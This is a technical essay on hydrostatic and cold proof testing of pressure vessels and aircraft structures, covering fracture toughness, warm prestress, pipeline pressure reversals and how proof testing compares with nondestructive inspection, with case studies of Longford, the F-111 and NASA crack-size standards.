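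Several passes are therefore weaker evidence than they look. Each one limits the size of crack at its own pressure and temperature. A drum that passed three times in water at 18°C could break at the same pressure at 5°C, with the same crack in it. (Warm loading can give a crack some protection against a later load in the cold, but that depends on how the vessel was loaded and unloaded.)

### A warm test for a cold vessel

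A crew can avoid a brittle fracture in the test by warming the water. The steel is then tougher, and larger cracks survive. The square law assumed the same toughness in the test and in service. If the two differ, it becomes

a_c / a_s = α² × (K_service / K_test)²

where K_service and K_test are the fracture toughness on the two occasions. If the toughness halves between the test and service, the last term is a quarter, so the critical crack shrinks to a quarter of its former size. A proof factor of 2 makes up for that exactly. Any lower factor leaves the critical crack smaller than the largest crack that could have passed.

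| Proof factor | Critical / screened crack size, same toughness | Toughness a quarter lower in service | Toughness half as high in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.56 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| 1.3 | 1.69 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.27 | 0.56 |
| 2.0 | 4.00 | 2.25 | 1.00 |

If the ratio is below 1, a vessel can pass its test and then break at working pressure the first time it gets cold, even if no crack has grown since the test. A 23 percent loss of toughness is enough to cancel the guarantee with the ASME factor of 1.3, compared with 33 percent with the old factor of 1.5.

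The handbook's steel vessel had a proof factor of 1.59 and a guaranteed life of two years. The deepest crack it could contain and still pass the test, 0.20 inches, has a stress intensity of about 57 ksi√in in service. If a cold night lowered the steel's toughness from 90 to 56 ksi√in, a crack that deep could break the vessel at its service pressure, so the test would no longer guarantee any life.

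The relevant proof factor is the test pressure divided by the pressure the vessel carries while cold. An operator can therefore recover the margin by keeping the pressure low until the steel has warmed up. At half its working pressure, a vessel tested at 1.3 times working pressure has an effective factor of 2.6, enough to cover a halving of toughness. This only works if the operator knows that the vessel is cold and that cold is dangerous.

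### The heat exchanger at Longford

At Esso's gas plant at Longford in Victoria, Australia, heat exchanger GP905 used hot oil to warm the liquid at the bottom of a processing tower. It normally ran at about 100°C. On 25 September 1998 the pumps circulating the oil stopped and stayed off for some hours. Cold liquid kept flowing through the exchanger, and the metal may have cooled to −48°C. These details come from the coroner's findings, *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*, which draw on the report of a Royal Commission.

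Staff restarted the flow of oil to warm a leaking neighbouring exchanger, GP922, whose flanges had distorted in the cold. The warm oil also reached GP905, where the sudden heating put extra stress on the cold metal, and one end of the exchanger broke in a brittle fracture. Clarke (2000), in *Longford Royal Commission into the Explosion and Fire on 25 September 1998*, puts the release at about 10 tonnes in one or two minutes. The vapour drifted to gas-fired heaters about 170 metres away and caught fire. Two men died and eight were injured. Homes and factories in Victoria lost their gas supply for 9 to 19 days, according to Kenney, Boult and Pitblado, in *Lessons for the Seveso Directive from Longford Australia*.

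No hydrostatic test, at any pressure, could have shown that GP905 would survive the conditions of that day. Plain water freezes at 0°C, so the metal in such a test would have been at least 48 degrees warmer than the lowest temperature estimated for the accident, and therefore tougher. The test also would not have reproduced the stress from warm oil on cold metal. A higher proof factor addresses only part of these differences.

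Safety depended on how people ran the plant. The Royal Commission thought that GP905 would probably have survived if the staff had restarted the pumps within a reasonable time. The judge who sentenced Esso for safety offences found that its employees, including supervisors, had no idea of the danger. One maintenance fitter did recognise it and left just before the explosion. The coroner quotes the judge as saying that the fitter had learned about the danger in the Navy.

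### The ASME rule on test temperature

Paragraph UG-99 of the ASME code recommends keeping the metal at least 30°F (17°C) above the vessel's lowest design temperature during a water test, though the metal does not have to be warmer than 120°F (48°C). The crew should also wait until the vessel and the water are at about the same temperature before applying the test pressure.

The 17°C margin is meant to reduce the risk of brittle fracture, as it is in gas tests, where it is compulsory. The specification for the Wolverhampton vessel checked the steel's toughness at 20°C, so the crew would have needed water at 37°C to keep the same margin above that temperature.

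The margin also makes the test worse at screening for cracks, because the steel is warmer in the test than it will be on its coldest day in service. In the transition region, 17 degrees can raise the toughness by 30 percent, enough to cancel a proof factor of 1.3. This weakness matters less to ASME, which uses the test mainly to find leaks, than it would to Tiffany and Masters. An owner who wants the test to provide evidence about cracks on a cold day needs either a higher test pressure or colder water, with people kept at a safe distance if the water is colder.

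### Testing in the cold on purpose: the F-111

Engineers can also find smaller cracks by testing at a low temperature, without raising the load. According to AFGROW, this works for some steels and titanium alloys but has almost no effect on aluminium or many nickel alloys.

The best-known example is the US Air Force's swing-wing F-111 aircraft. Its wings pivoted on fittings made of D6ac, a very strong steel. In ground tests, a wing structure had survived 16,000 simulated flight hours, which the Air Force took as evidence for a service life of 6,000 hours. On 22 December 1969, an F-111 with about 100 flight hours lost its left wing as it pulled up from a rocket-firing pass in Nevada.

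According to *Review of F-111 Structural Materials*, an Australian defence report by Mills, Clark and colleagues (2001), the factory had left a flaw 5.72 mm deep in a plate 7.26 mm thick, and fatigue deepened it by only 0.44 mm before the plate broke. Inspectors had missed the flaw because their ultrasound could not detect one at that angle and their magnetic field was too weak. The flaw was already 93 percent of its final depth when the aircraft was new. By the square law, a test at the crash stress would have broken the fitting then if cold had lowered its toughness by at least 4 percent.

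C. F. Tiffany, whose work at Boeing had made the proof test a way to measure cracks, sat on the panel that proposed testing the aircraft cold. According to Lincoln (2000), in *Effect of Aircraft Failures on USAF Structural Requirements*, engineers chilled each aircraft to −40°C with its wings swept back at 56 degrees, then loaded it to 7.33 times its weight in one direction (+7.33g) and 2.4 times in the other (−2.4g).

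Those were the design limit loads, the highest the aircraft was meant to meet in flight. For an aircraft flown to its limits, the proof factor was therefore only 1, so a warm test would have provided no margin, and all of the margin came from the cold. If chilling cut the toughness by a quarter, for example, the largest crack that could survive the test would be 56 percent of the critical size in warmer flight. A warm test would need a proof factor of 1.33 to give the same margin.

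The method also suited steel of uneven toughness. Slow and uneven cooling in the factory had made the toughness of D6ac steel vary by a factor of three, according to Mills and colleagues. A fitting with low toughness would break in the test unless any crack in it was correspondingly small, as with the badly made weld that Viking's engineers considered.

By February 1972 the Air Force had tested 340 aircraft. Two broke in this first programme. In 1970 a tail pivot shaft failed at 88 percent of the maximum load, and investigators found a patch of metal with the wrong heat treatment. In 1971 the lower plate of a wing box, the structure that joins the two wings, failed at 57.5 percent of the full upward load. Stress corrosion had started a crack at a bolt hole.

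Cracks kept growing in service, so the aircraft had to return for further tests. Lincoln gives the interval as about 1,500 flight hours and AFGROW as 1,000. Australia repeated the test every seven years, according to DSTO's *Characterisation of D6AC Steel Using A Unified Constitutive Model* (1997). In 1973 the engineers added a load case with the wings further forward, to put more stress on the lower plate of the wing box, and in 1986 they added a −3g case. In all, eleven aircraft suffered major failures in the cold tests. One that failed in 1988 had a crack that inspectors had already found, but the record was lost and nobody repaired the crack.

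Lincoln argues that all of those aircraft would have failed in flight before reaching the life that the fatigue tests had supported. Mills and colleagues add that the F-111 had no further structural failures in flight after the recovery programme. Better inspection and better bolts partly explain this. The test may also have helped to cause some of the eleven failures.

The doubtful cases are two Australian aircraft whose wing fittings broke in 1981 and 1982. Their cracks were in the upper plate, which a high upward load compresses. The steel at the end of a stiffener yielded in compression, and removing the load left it in tension, so a crack could start there. Mills and colleagues report that crews used to rehearse the test at room temperature, where the steel yields more easily, and that these rehearsals may have led to several failures.

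In *Development of a Composite Repair and the Associated Inspection Intervals*, Jones, Molent and colleagues calculated that the cold test also made the steel yield heavily at that spot. The Australian air force began bonding boron-fibre patches over it before each aircraft's next test, and the patches cut the stress there by about 30 percent. Some of the early patches failed in the cold test too. After the engineers changed the patches and the bonding method, ten aircraft passed.

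## What the overload does to the cracks that survive it

The F-111's cold tests damaged some of the wing fittings they were meant to check by making the steel yield. Yielding at a crack tip can also help a part, by raising the load it can later bear in the cold and by slowing fatigue for a while. In tough metal, though, the same overload may lengthen the crack.

### Warm prestress

When a cracked plate of ferritic steel is loaded while warm enough to be tough, the metal at the crack tip yields and hardens, and the sharp tip opens into a small rounded notch. When some of the load comes off, the elastic metal around the stretched zone springs back and squeezes it, leaving the tip in compression.

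If the plate then cools until the steel is brittle, the crack does not run while K stays constant or falls, even if K is above the toughness of the cold steel. A brittle crack starts when the stress just ahead of the tip is high enough to split grains, and that stress rises only if the tip is loaded further. If the load rises again in the cold, it first has to overcome the compression at the tip, and the blunted tip concentrates the stress less, so the crack usually starts at a K above the cold toughness.

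This effect is called warm prestress. *Warm Pre-Stress Tests of the Irradiated RPV Base Material*, which covers the type of steel used in the Swiss reactor Beznau 1, describes it as an increase in "apparent" fracture toughness. The steel is no tougher, and a new crack elsewhere in the plate would still start to grow at the original toughness value.

The first technical report of the US Heavy-Section Steel Technology Program, in 1969, evaluated periodic proof testing and warm prestressing for nuclear reactor vessels. Nuclear engineers worried most about an accident in which cold emergency water chills a hot vessel that radiation has made brittle. The rest of the wall keeps the chilled inner surface from shrinking freely, and the resulting tension pulls open any crack there. K rises and then falls as the cold spreads through the wall, but the metal at the crack tip keeps getting colder. Its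 toughness may therefore drop below K only after K has begun to fall.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory reproduced this in thick steel cylinders. Cheverton, Iskander and Ball describe eight thermal-shock experiments in which cracks started, ran and stopped, and in which warm prestress also appeared while K was falling. The laboratory then added internal pressure. *Pressurized-thermal-shock test of 6-in.-thick pressure vessels* describes a vessel with a wall 148 mm thick and a flaw one metre long. The team heated the vessel to about 290°C and put it through three combined changes of pressure and temperature.

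*Pressurized Thermal Shock Experiments with Thick Vessels* (Bryan, 1988) describes a crack that ran and stopped twice, so it was capable of running. But it stayed still during the warm prestress phases, even though the stress intensity K was 50 to 90 percent above the estimated toughness. Bryan concluded that warm prestress was effective in preventing brittle fracture from starting. At one stage K began to rise again and the crack still did not run, but the load never became high enough to show how much protection was left.

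European laboratories later tested the reloading step. In the SMILE project, small specimens of French reactor steel did not crack while the load was falling, and afterwards they broke at a higher K than usual. A model vessel in Stuttgart, with a shallow crack around its circumference, broke only on reloading. In another project, NESC-7, a French laboratory loaded a notched, cross-shaped specimen, cooled it and then broke it. ENEA, the Italian research agency, compared the result with a computer simulation.

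European regulators have moved only gradually towards including warm prestress in safety analyses. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research database, European analyses left the effect out when the SMILE project began, and the project set out to propose a common way of including it. The Swedish nuclear regulator, SSM (2022), calls warm prestress beneficial under certain conditions. It published a study of the mechanisms as Swedish reactors reached the roughly 40 years of operation that their designers had assumed. Including the effect could let an owner show a larger margin in an ageing vessel.

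### Why a proof test gives less protection

The deepest crack that could survive the handbook vessel's test has a K of 90 ksi√in during the test and 57 in service. Suppose the steel shows the warm prestress effect, and a cold night cuts its toughness to 56. If the crew lowered the pressure from the test level to the working level and never raised it again, K would not have risen in the cold, so the crack should not run even though K exceeds the toughness.

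In practice the crew releases all the pressure and drains the water. If the vessel then goes into service cold, K rises from zero, and the rule about constant or falling K no longer applies. The owner has to rely on the increase in apparent toughness, which is less certain. That increase occurs only if the test was warmer than the service.

Chell and colleagues think it reasonable to leave warm prestress out of a proof test analysis, because cracks may grow in service and a small amount of growth can remove the effect. A rough calculation for the handbook's vessel shows how soon that might happen. In thick metal, the yielded zone ahead of a crack is about this long:

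(1/3π) × (K / yield strength)²

With a stress intensity factor (K) of 90 ksi√in and a yield strength of about 200 ksi, the plastic zone at the crack tip is 0.02 inches long. At the slowest fatigue rate in the handbook's growth table, the crack would cross the zone in about six months, but the owner wanted a two-year guarantee.

Metals that do not fail by splitting along crystal planes gain little from the overload. Shah (1974), in *Effects of Proof Loads and Combined Mode Loadings on Fracture*, reports tests on cracked aluminium and titanium specimens at room temperature and in liquid nitrogen and liquid hydrogen. The proof loads had little or no beneficial effect on later strength and crack growth, and they did no measurable harm.

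### Slower fatigue after an overload

An overload can slow fatigue crack growth in aluminium. It permanently stretches the metal ahead of the crack tip, and as the crack grows into this metal, its faces press together behind the tip before the load is fully removed. Only part of each load cycle then acts on the tip. If this closure cuts the range of the stress intensity factor K by a fifth, and the growth rate is proportional to the cube of that range, the crack grows at about half its former speed.

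*An evaluation of the pressure proof test concept for thin sheet 2024-T3* reports tests on flat aluminium panels with cracks like those along the riveted joints of airliner fuselages. Panels lasted longer in fatigue after a proof load than without one, but the minimum assured life was 550 pressure cycles for a proof factor of 1.33 and 1,530 for a factor of 1.5. An aircraft making five flights a day would reach those limits in about four months and ten months, respectively.

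The panels' longer lives were found by comparing similar cracks with and without the overload. But the life that a proof test assures is calculated from the longest crack that could have survived the test, and in thin sheet that crack is already close to the length that would break the fuselage. The US Federal Aviation Administration and NASA decided not to support proof testing of ageing airliners. One reason, given in *Evaluation of the concept of pressure proof testing fuselage structures*, is that airlines would have to repeat the test at regular intervals, because a single test does not assure an indefinite life.

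Slower crack growth is likely to matter only when the proof load is well above the service load. *Proof-Test-Based Life Prediction of High-Toughness Pressure Vessels* reports tests on tough steel pipes in which a proof test at 2.4 times operating pressure slowed later fatigue crack growth enough to outweigh the damage done during the proof test. At low proof levels the benefit was small. Few vessels could withstand a factor of 2.4, since a wall designed to two-thirds of its yield strength yields at a factor of 1.5.

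An overload can also leave a crack slightly open, which makes it easier to find. Chell and colleagues mention that engine combustor cases for the C-5 transport aircraft went through several proof cycles in 1969. In six of them, inspectors using dye then found cracks they could not have detected before the test.

### Tearing during the test

In tough metal, a crack can tear during the test and then stop before the part fails. *Evaluating Stability of Defects*, a study of gas pipelines, cites experiments in which tearing began at 91 percent of the pressure that would have broken the pipe if raised without a pause. When the pressure was held within 5 percent of that breaking pressure, the crack eventually tore through. The exact percentages apply only to the steels in those experiments.

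A test on tough metal therefore leaves the smallest cracks almost unchanged and breaks the parts with the largest ones. Cracks of intermediate size grow, but the parts survive. Even a small tear shortens a part's life. If a crack in the handbook's vessel tore about a quarter of a millimetre deeper, from 0.189 to 0.200 inches, the vessel would lose about 100 of its remaining 860 days. The two-year guarantee would still hold, because it already assumes a crack 0.20 inches deep.

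### Failure at a lower pressure

Tearing can also make a pipe break at a pressure it has already survived. Pipeline engineers call this a pressure reversal. They see it often because a long pipeline contains many flaws. When one pipe breaks in a test, the crew has to release the pressure, repair the break and start again, which puts every other flaw in the section through another pressure cycle.

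Some of the damage happens as the pressure falls. The metal at the crack tip, stretched almost to its limit, yields again in compression. This uses up part of its remaining ability to stretch, so on the next loading it may tear at a lower pressure. According to *Evaluating Stability of Defects*, drops of 1 or 2 percent in this pressure are fairly common in older pipelines with many similar flaws, and drops of 5 percent occasionally happen.

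The same study lists the breaks in a test of 237 miles of 16-inch pipe, with a target pressure of 1,794 psi. Forty-seven of them came after an earlier break had forced the crew to start again. Of these, 19 came below the previous peak pressure, by at most 60 psi, or about 3 percent of the target. Two came at exactly the previous peak and 26 above it.

A reversal is dangerous to the public only if it is large enough to cancel the whole margin between test pressure and working pressure. *Evaluating Stability of Defects* fitted a normal distribution to the 47 breaks and calculated the chance of this the next time the operator pressurises the line:

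| Proof factor | Drop needed for a break at working pressure | Calculated chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 20% | 1 in 109 trillion |
| 1.18 | 15% | 1 in 170 million |
| 1.10 | 9% | 1 in 2,200 |
| 1.04 | 4% | 1 in 18 |

The chances in the first two rows are unreliable, because data on 47 breaks, with no drop above about 3 percent, cannot be used to establish how rare a drop of 15 or 20 percent is. Better evidence for the factor of 1.25 comes from a survey, cited in the study, of 31 operators with 37,000 miles of gas pipeline tested to at least that level. None of those lines had later ruptured at an original manufacturing defect. The last two rows are closer to the data, and they suggest that a mild test of a pipeline with many flaws can leave a real risk of failure on the next loading.

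In an abstract on ScienceGate's *pressure reversal* page, Leis, Zhu and Cosham discuss pipelines that pass the test and then fail as the operator raises the pressure to return them to service. They attribute these failures to slow growth of a flaw that was close to failure when the test ended.

### Holding the pressure and letting it down

A crack that is close to failure can keep tearing while the pressure is steady, so a longer hold breaks a few more pipes and lengthens the cracks in others. Michael Baker Jr., Inc.'s *Spike Hydrostatic Test Evaluation* (2004), written for the US pipeline regulator, illustrates this with four hypothetical flaws. The worst fails after about ten minutes and the next after a little over two hours. The other two would need more than a day. An eight-hour hold removes the first two flaws and enlarges the other two. Extending the hold to 24 hours enlarges the remaining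 two further without removing either.

The best hold time depends on how many flaws of each size the pipe contains, which nobody knows beforehand. Michael Baker Jr., Inc. recommends a short "spike" at high pressure to break pipes with dangerous cracks, followed by a longer leak test at a lower pressure. In the experiments it cites, lowering the pressure by at least 5 percent stopped the surviving flaws from growing.

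US rules, as published on FindLaw, now include a test of this kind, lasting at least eight hours at a baseline pressure. Within the first two hours, the operator must raise the pressure to 1.5 times the maximum allowable operating pressure or to the pipe's specified minimum yield strength, whichever is lower, and hold it there for at least 15 minutes. For a pipe that operates at 72 percent of that yield strength, the spike is 1.39 times working pressure. Lowering the pressure from there to 1.25 times working pressure is a 10 percent cut, twice the 5 percent in the experiments.

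Holding the pressure does not always make a crack run, even a very large one. *Test of 6-in.-thick Pressure Vessels* (Bryan, Cate and colleagues, 1978) describes a vessel with a flaw 18 inches long and 5.3 inches deep in a 6-inch wall. The researchers sealed the inside with a thin metal patch so that the vessel could stay under gas pressure after the flaw broke through. The remaining metal behind the flaw gave way at 144 MPa. They kept the pressure on for another 30 minutes, and the vessel showed no sign of bursting.

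Releasing the pressure slowly is particularly harmful if the test fluid attacks the metal. A crack that grows while the pressure is rising or at its peak may break the vessel and so be detected. The crack may keep growing as the pressure falls, but the load is soon too low to break the vessel. Chell and colleagues cite C. F. Tiffany's warning about this and say that, after a test in high-pressure hydrogen, the crew must release the pressure fast enough to keep such growth small.

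Unloading can also damage a part whose critical spot was not in tension during the test. Metal that yields in compression beside a notch ends up in tension when the load comes off, as it did in the F-111's upper wing plates. Chell and colleagues mention a notched bar that survived a compressive load and then broke during unloading. In a pressure vessel, this could happen at the curved edge of a dished end, where internal pressure can compress the metal in the circumferential direction.

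### Repeated proof cycles

If one overload can lengthen a crack, several should lengthen it more. Tiffany argued that repeated proof cycles have no benefit and may do damage, and engineers generally accept this for brittle metals. A brittle part whose crack is just too small to break it in the first cycle will almost certainly survive a second at the same load, so repeating the test reveals very little more.

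Rocketdyne, which built the space shuttle's main engines, came to the opposite view about ductile parts and began repeating the test after some parts passed once and then failed a second test. Later parts broke on the second to fifth cycles, at pressures well below the one they had survived on the first. The failures usually started at undetected flaws that took up much of the wall in thin sections. Engineers judged that several of these parts would have posed a serious risk in service.

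The broken parts are strong evidence that a single cycle missed dangerous cracks, but weaker evidence about whether the extra cycles helped the parts that survived. Rocketdyne's engines had a good service record wherever the company used the method, but many other things affect how long an engine part lasts. Chell and colleagues accept the record as practical evidence but note that nobody yet had a complete theory to explain it. Three of the five authors worked for Rocketdyne's parent company.

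Tiffany and Rocketdyne can both be right, because extra proof cycles can damage every cracked part that survives and still improve the batch. Suppose 1,000 ductile parts have survived one cycle. Twenty have near-critical cracks, and half of those would fail in service. Another 80 have moderate cracks, and 1 percent of those would fail. The rest are sound.

In this invented example, four more cycles break 16 of the 20 parts with near-critical cracks. They also make four of the moderate cracks near-critical and lengthen the other 76 enough to double their chance of causing failure. The table compares this batch with one that has the same moderate cracks but no near-critical ones.

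| | 20 near-critical parts | No near-critical parts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected service failures after one cycle | 10.8 | 0.8 |
| Parts broken by four more cycles | 16 | 0 |
| Expected service failures after five cycles | 5.5 | 3.5 |

The extra cycles do the same damage to each moderate crack in both batches, but they halve the number of service failures in the first batch and more than quadruple it in the second.

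Some earlier researchers suggested that repeated cycles would allow a lower proof pressure and so reduce the damage. Chell and colleagues could not see the logic, because a lower pressure lets larger cracks survive.

### Deciding whether a test did net good

An analyst has to compare the chance of failure in service with and without the test. The analyst first estimates the crack sizes in the new parts, then removes the parts that the test would break, lengthens the cracks that would tear, and calculates how many of the remaining parts would fail under the service loads. Repeating the calculation without the test shows how much difference the test makes. The same method can compare one test cycle with five, or a short hold with a long one.

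The result depends heavily on how many parts are close to failure. With the invented numbers above, four extra cycles reduce service failures only if at least seven of the 1,000 parts have near-critical cracks. In the first batch, the extra cycles break 16 parts on the stand and prevent about five service failures, so they save money if a service failure costs more than about three times as much as a part broken on the stand.

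Few manufacturers know their crack sizes well enough to do this with confidence, but they can get some of the data from the test. If parts keep breaking on the second and third cycles, many of the parts that passed the first were probably close to failure. If no parts break on those later cycles, near-critical cracks are probably rare, and another cycle will mostly lengthen the cracks that remain.

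## Inspection compared with proof testing as a way to find flaws

A manufacturer can also inspect the vessels in a batch for cracks. In a penetrant inspection, an inspector spreads fluorescent dye over a part, wipes it off and watches for dye seeping back out of cracks. An eddy current probe sets up small electric currents in the metal and detects where a crack disturbs them. Ultrasound returns an echo from a crack, and radiography shows it on an X-ray image. These methods can find cracks far too small to break a vessel in a proof test. But inspectors miss some cracks, so a vessel that passes inspection may still be cracked.

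### Measuring what inspectors miss

An inspector's chance of finding a crack rises with the crack's size, usually along an S-shaped curve. To measure this probability-of-detection curve, researchers grow fatigue cracks of many sizes in metal plates and give the plates to inspectors who do not know where the cracks are. They record a hit or a miss for each crack, break the plates open to measure the cracks, and fit a curve to the results. The curve is uncertain because the number of cracks is limited, so they also calculate a lower confidence bound.

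The 90/95 size is the crack size at which the lower curve reaches 90 percent. With 95 percent confidence, the inspector finds at least nine in ten cracks of that size. The inspector may still miss up to one in ten of them, and a smaller share of larger cracks.

A simpler demonstration uses cracks of a single size. Parker, Koshti and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)*, describe the usual NASA version, in which the inspector must find 29 cracks out of 29. An inspector who finds exactly 90 percent of such cracks would get a perfect score by luck with these chances:

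0.9^28 = 0.052 and 0.9^29 = 0.047

Twenty-nine is therefore the smallest perfect score that a 90 percent inspector would reach less than 5 percent of the time. An inspector who misses one crack can go on to 46 and pass with 45. The chance of at most one miss in 46 is

0.9^46 + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9^45 = 0.048

which is again just below 5 percent. (A 90 percent inspector who gets both chances passes about 7 percent of the time, so the combined procedure is slightly weaker than its label.) The demonstration is hard on good inspectors. Someone who finds 95 percent of the cracks has only a 23 percent chance of a perfect 29. The set also needs plates without cracks, or an inspector could pass by reporting a crack every time.

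### How NASA set its standard crack sizes

NASA used proof tests to screen Apollo's pressure vessels, but the reusable Space Shuttle had to be free of flaws too small for a proof test to find. Its engineers needed to know how large a crack to assume could remain after an inspection. Parker and colleagues traced the sizes the engineers chose to a 1973 trial by C. R. Bishop of Rockwell International. NASA still used most of those sizes fifty years later.

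Bishop's inspectors examined 420 fatigue cracks in flat aluminium plates, with five to seven inspectors for each method. Bishop wanted a crack size at which 95 percent of all qualified inspectors would meet the 90/95 standard, so that NASA would not have to test each inspector. To get enough cracks for the statistics, Bishop grouped small ones with much larger ones. The cracks in one eddy current group ranged from 0.017 to 0.178 inches deep. The large cracks were easier to find and raised the whole group's score, so the calculated sizes were too small.

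For penetrant inspection, a second mistake nearly cancelled the first. Bishop took the square root of a number ten times too large and got a crack area of 0.0096 square inches instead of 0.0040. Parker and colleagues reanalysed the data with modern methods and got 0.0087. NASA's standard penetrant crack, 0.075 inches deep and 0.150 inches long, has an area of 0.0088.

The other sizes did less well in the reanalysis:

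| Method | Standard crack, depth × length (in) | Inspectors expected to meet 90/95 |
|---|---|---|
| Penetrant | 0.075 × 0.150 | 95% |
| Penetrant | 0.025 × 0.250 | 51% |
| Eddy current | 0.050 × 0.100 | 85% |
| Eddy current | 0.020 × 0.200 | 17% |
| Ultrasound | 0.065 × 0.130 | 42% |
| Ultrasound | 0.030 × 0.300 | 45% |
| Radiography | 70% of the wall thickness deep | 50% |

The eddy current figures come from only four inspectors and may be too pessimistic. The radiography figure may be too optimistic, because the laboratories had chemically etched all the plates, which probably widened the cracks, and NASA's standard does not require etching before an X-ray. For cracks at edges and holes, the reviewers found no supporting trial and concluded that most of the sizes came from engineering judgement.

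Parker and colleagues know of no failure attributed to the standard sizes. This is somewhat reassuring, but serious cracks are rare in aerospace metal, so the lack of failures is only weak evidence of how many an inspector would miss. The current edition, NASA's *Nondestructive Evaluation Requirements for Fracture-Critical Metallic Components* (2023), came out the year after the review.

For pressure vessels, NASA often relies on specialist inspectors who have each passed a demonstration on a smaller crack, 0.025 inches deep and 0.050 inches long. The vessel must then survive four service lifetimes with such a crack in the worst place. In *Some Observations on Damage Tolerance Analyses in Pressure Vessels*, Raju, Dawicke and Hampton found that a crack shape between the longest and the roundest in the standard gave the shortest life in their examples for eddy current and ultrasound. Analysts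 often check only those two extremes, so they can miss the shortest life.

### The PISC trials on reactor steel

Penetrant cannot reveal a crack buried in a reactor wall, so nuclear inspectors rely on ultrasound. The Programme for the Inspection of Steel Components (PISC) sent thick welded plates with deliberate flaws from one inspection team to the next. In the first round, the teams mostly followed ASME's 1974 inspection rules. Crutzen calls their performance "somewhat poor" in *The major results of the PISCII Round Robin test*, although overlapping flaws made the results hard to interpret and the plates had few flaws of intermediate size.

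The second round, PISC II, ended in 1984. Fifty teams from 15 countries examined four steel assemblies containing 120 flaws. Two of the assemblies included reactor nozzles. The organisers then cut the assemblies up to examine the flaws directly.

How much the teams found depended strongly on their procedure. Under the ASME-type procedures, teams recorded an echo only if it reached a set fraction of a reference echo. Lowering that fraction from 50 to 20 percent raised the detection rate and the share of serious flaws that teams correctly rejected. Adding a probe that sent sound into the steel at 70 degrees helped teams find cracks near the inner surface, where they matter most.

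The best teams combined standard and advanced techniques, and they found and correctly rejected nearly every serious flaw. When the analysts added 3 to 6 mm to the sizes these teams reported, the teams would have rejected every flaw they should have. The same allowance did not correct the results of the ASME-type procedures, because those procedures had failed to detect some of the flaws. Most of the best procedures took weeks of data analysis by highly qualified staff, but one team scanned a nozzle assembly in under an hour and still did well.

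The inspection teams were worse at sizing flaws than at detecting them. According to Crutzen, the hardest case was a smooth, sharp-edged crack at least 25 mm high near the inner surface, whose size teams were likely to underestimate. This error is dangerous because it could lead an owner to keep a cracked vessel in service.

PISC II probably overstated how well some inspectors would perform on site, because they worked in laboratories instead of beside a reactor. Most of the flaws were artificial, and the organisers planned a third round with real flaws and larger assemblies. Realistic flaws are also difficult to make. Fong, of the US National Bureau of Standards, analysed an American trial on an 11-inch plate with 15 implanted flaws. When researchers cut up the plate in 1984, they found that the method for making cracks had not reliably produced the intended sizes.

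### From written rules to practical exams

These older detection results changed how the nuclear industry qualifies inspectors. Doctor, Cumblidge and colleagues write that ASME's ultrasonic rules prescribed the procedure in detail until trials such as PISC, and defects missed in the field, showed that ultrasonic inspection had to become more reliable. Inspectors now often have to show that they can find cracks in test blocks. *Nondestructive Evaluation* (2008), from EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, gives an average pass rate of 57 percent for ultrasonic examiners requalifying to find stress corrosion cracks.

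Modern equipment can do much better than the PISC teams on a well-defined task. DNV GL, a certification company, qualified an automated ultrasonic system for carbon steel with a 90/95 size of 0.66 mm in flaw height, regardless of flaw length. The system's height measurements were mostly between 0.76 mm too small and 1.0 mm too large.

Inspection results depend on the technique and the part. In a trial on reactor nozzles, PNNL, a US national laboratory, found that one ultrasonic technique and one eddy current technique had a high probability of detecting flaws longer than 5 mm, while another eddy current technique performed relatively poorly. Newer qualifications replace some of the test blocks with computer models of the inspection. *Probability of detection of an automated ultrasonic testing inspection system* (2026) describes this approach for the seamless pipe industry.

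However, an inspection's reliability depends on its procedure and its records. Inspectors found large numbers of flaws in two Belgian reactor vessels decades after the vessels entered service. Parker and colleagues, discussing Bishop's eddy current data, cite a reanalysis that found misses unrelated to crack size. Someone had probably skipped those cracks or failed to record them.

### The two methods on one vessel

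The handbook's steel vessel, with a hoop stress of 100 ksi in service, can serve for a comparison. Suppose the owner tests it at 1.5 times working pressure, which raises the stress to 150 ksi. The deepest semicircular crack that could survive is then

a_s = (1/π) × (KIc / (0.713 × 150))²

where 0.713 is 1.12 × 2/π, from the handbook's formula for K. For an alloy with a toughness of 40 ksi√in, this gives 0.045 inches. For a steel with a toughness of 120, it gives 0.40 inches, the whole thickness of the wall.

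The table compares these sizes with NASA's standard crack size for penetrant inspection. The lifetimes are based on the handbook's growth rates for all three metals. They don't account for stress corrosion in the brittle alloy or include a safety factor.

| | Brittle alloy | Handbook's steel | Tough steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture toughness (ksi√in) | 40 | 90 | 120 |
| Crack depth at which the life ends (in) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
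| Screened crack depth (in) | 0.045 | 0.225 | 0.40 |
| 90/95 crack depth, penetrant (in) | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Life from the screened crack (years) | 7.2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Life from the 90/95 crack (years) | 2.2 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The proof test assures more than three times as much life as inspection for the brittle alloy, but inspection assures much more life for the other two alloys. The two methods assure equal life at a toughness of about 52 ksi√in. If the inspection is done by a specialist who can reliably find a crack 0.025 inches deep, the proof test assures more life only at a toughness below about 30 ksi√in.

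An ordinary vessel built to the ASME code carries much less stress. At the code's test stress of about 22 ksi, the proof test would find smaller cracks than a standard penetrant inspection only if the steel's toughness were below about 8 ksi√in, far lower than any steel a builder would use. For these vessels, inspection is the better way to find cracks.

The choice of inspection method matters as much as the metal. Penetrant works only on cracks that open at a surface the inspector can reach. If the owner of the handbook's vessel had only radiography, the standard crack would be 0.28 inches deep, or 70 percent of the wall thickness, and the proof test would rule out smaller cracks than the inspection. NASA's sizes also come from flat plates, and NASA warns in its standard that they may not apply to welds, where many vessels crack.

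The lives in the table mean slightly different things for the two methods. If the stress and toughness are right, a vessel that survives the proof test has no lengthwise crack deeper than the screened size anywhere in the cylinder. Pressure loads every part of the wall at once, including places that an inspector can't reach or might forget, and nobody has to interpret an ultrasonic echo. An inspection can miss up to one in ten cracks of the 90/95 size, more or less at random. But the proof test leaves every crack below its screened size, which in a tough steel means nearly all cracks.

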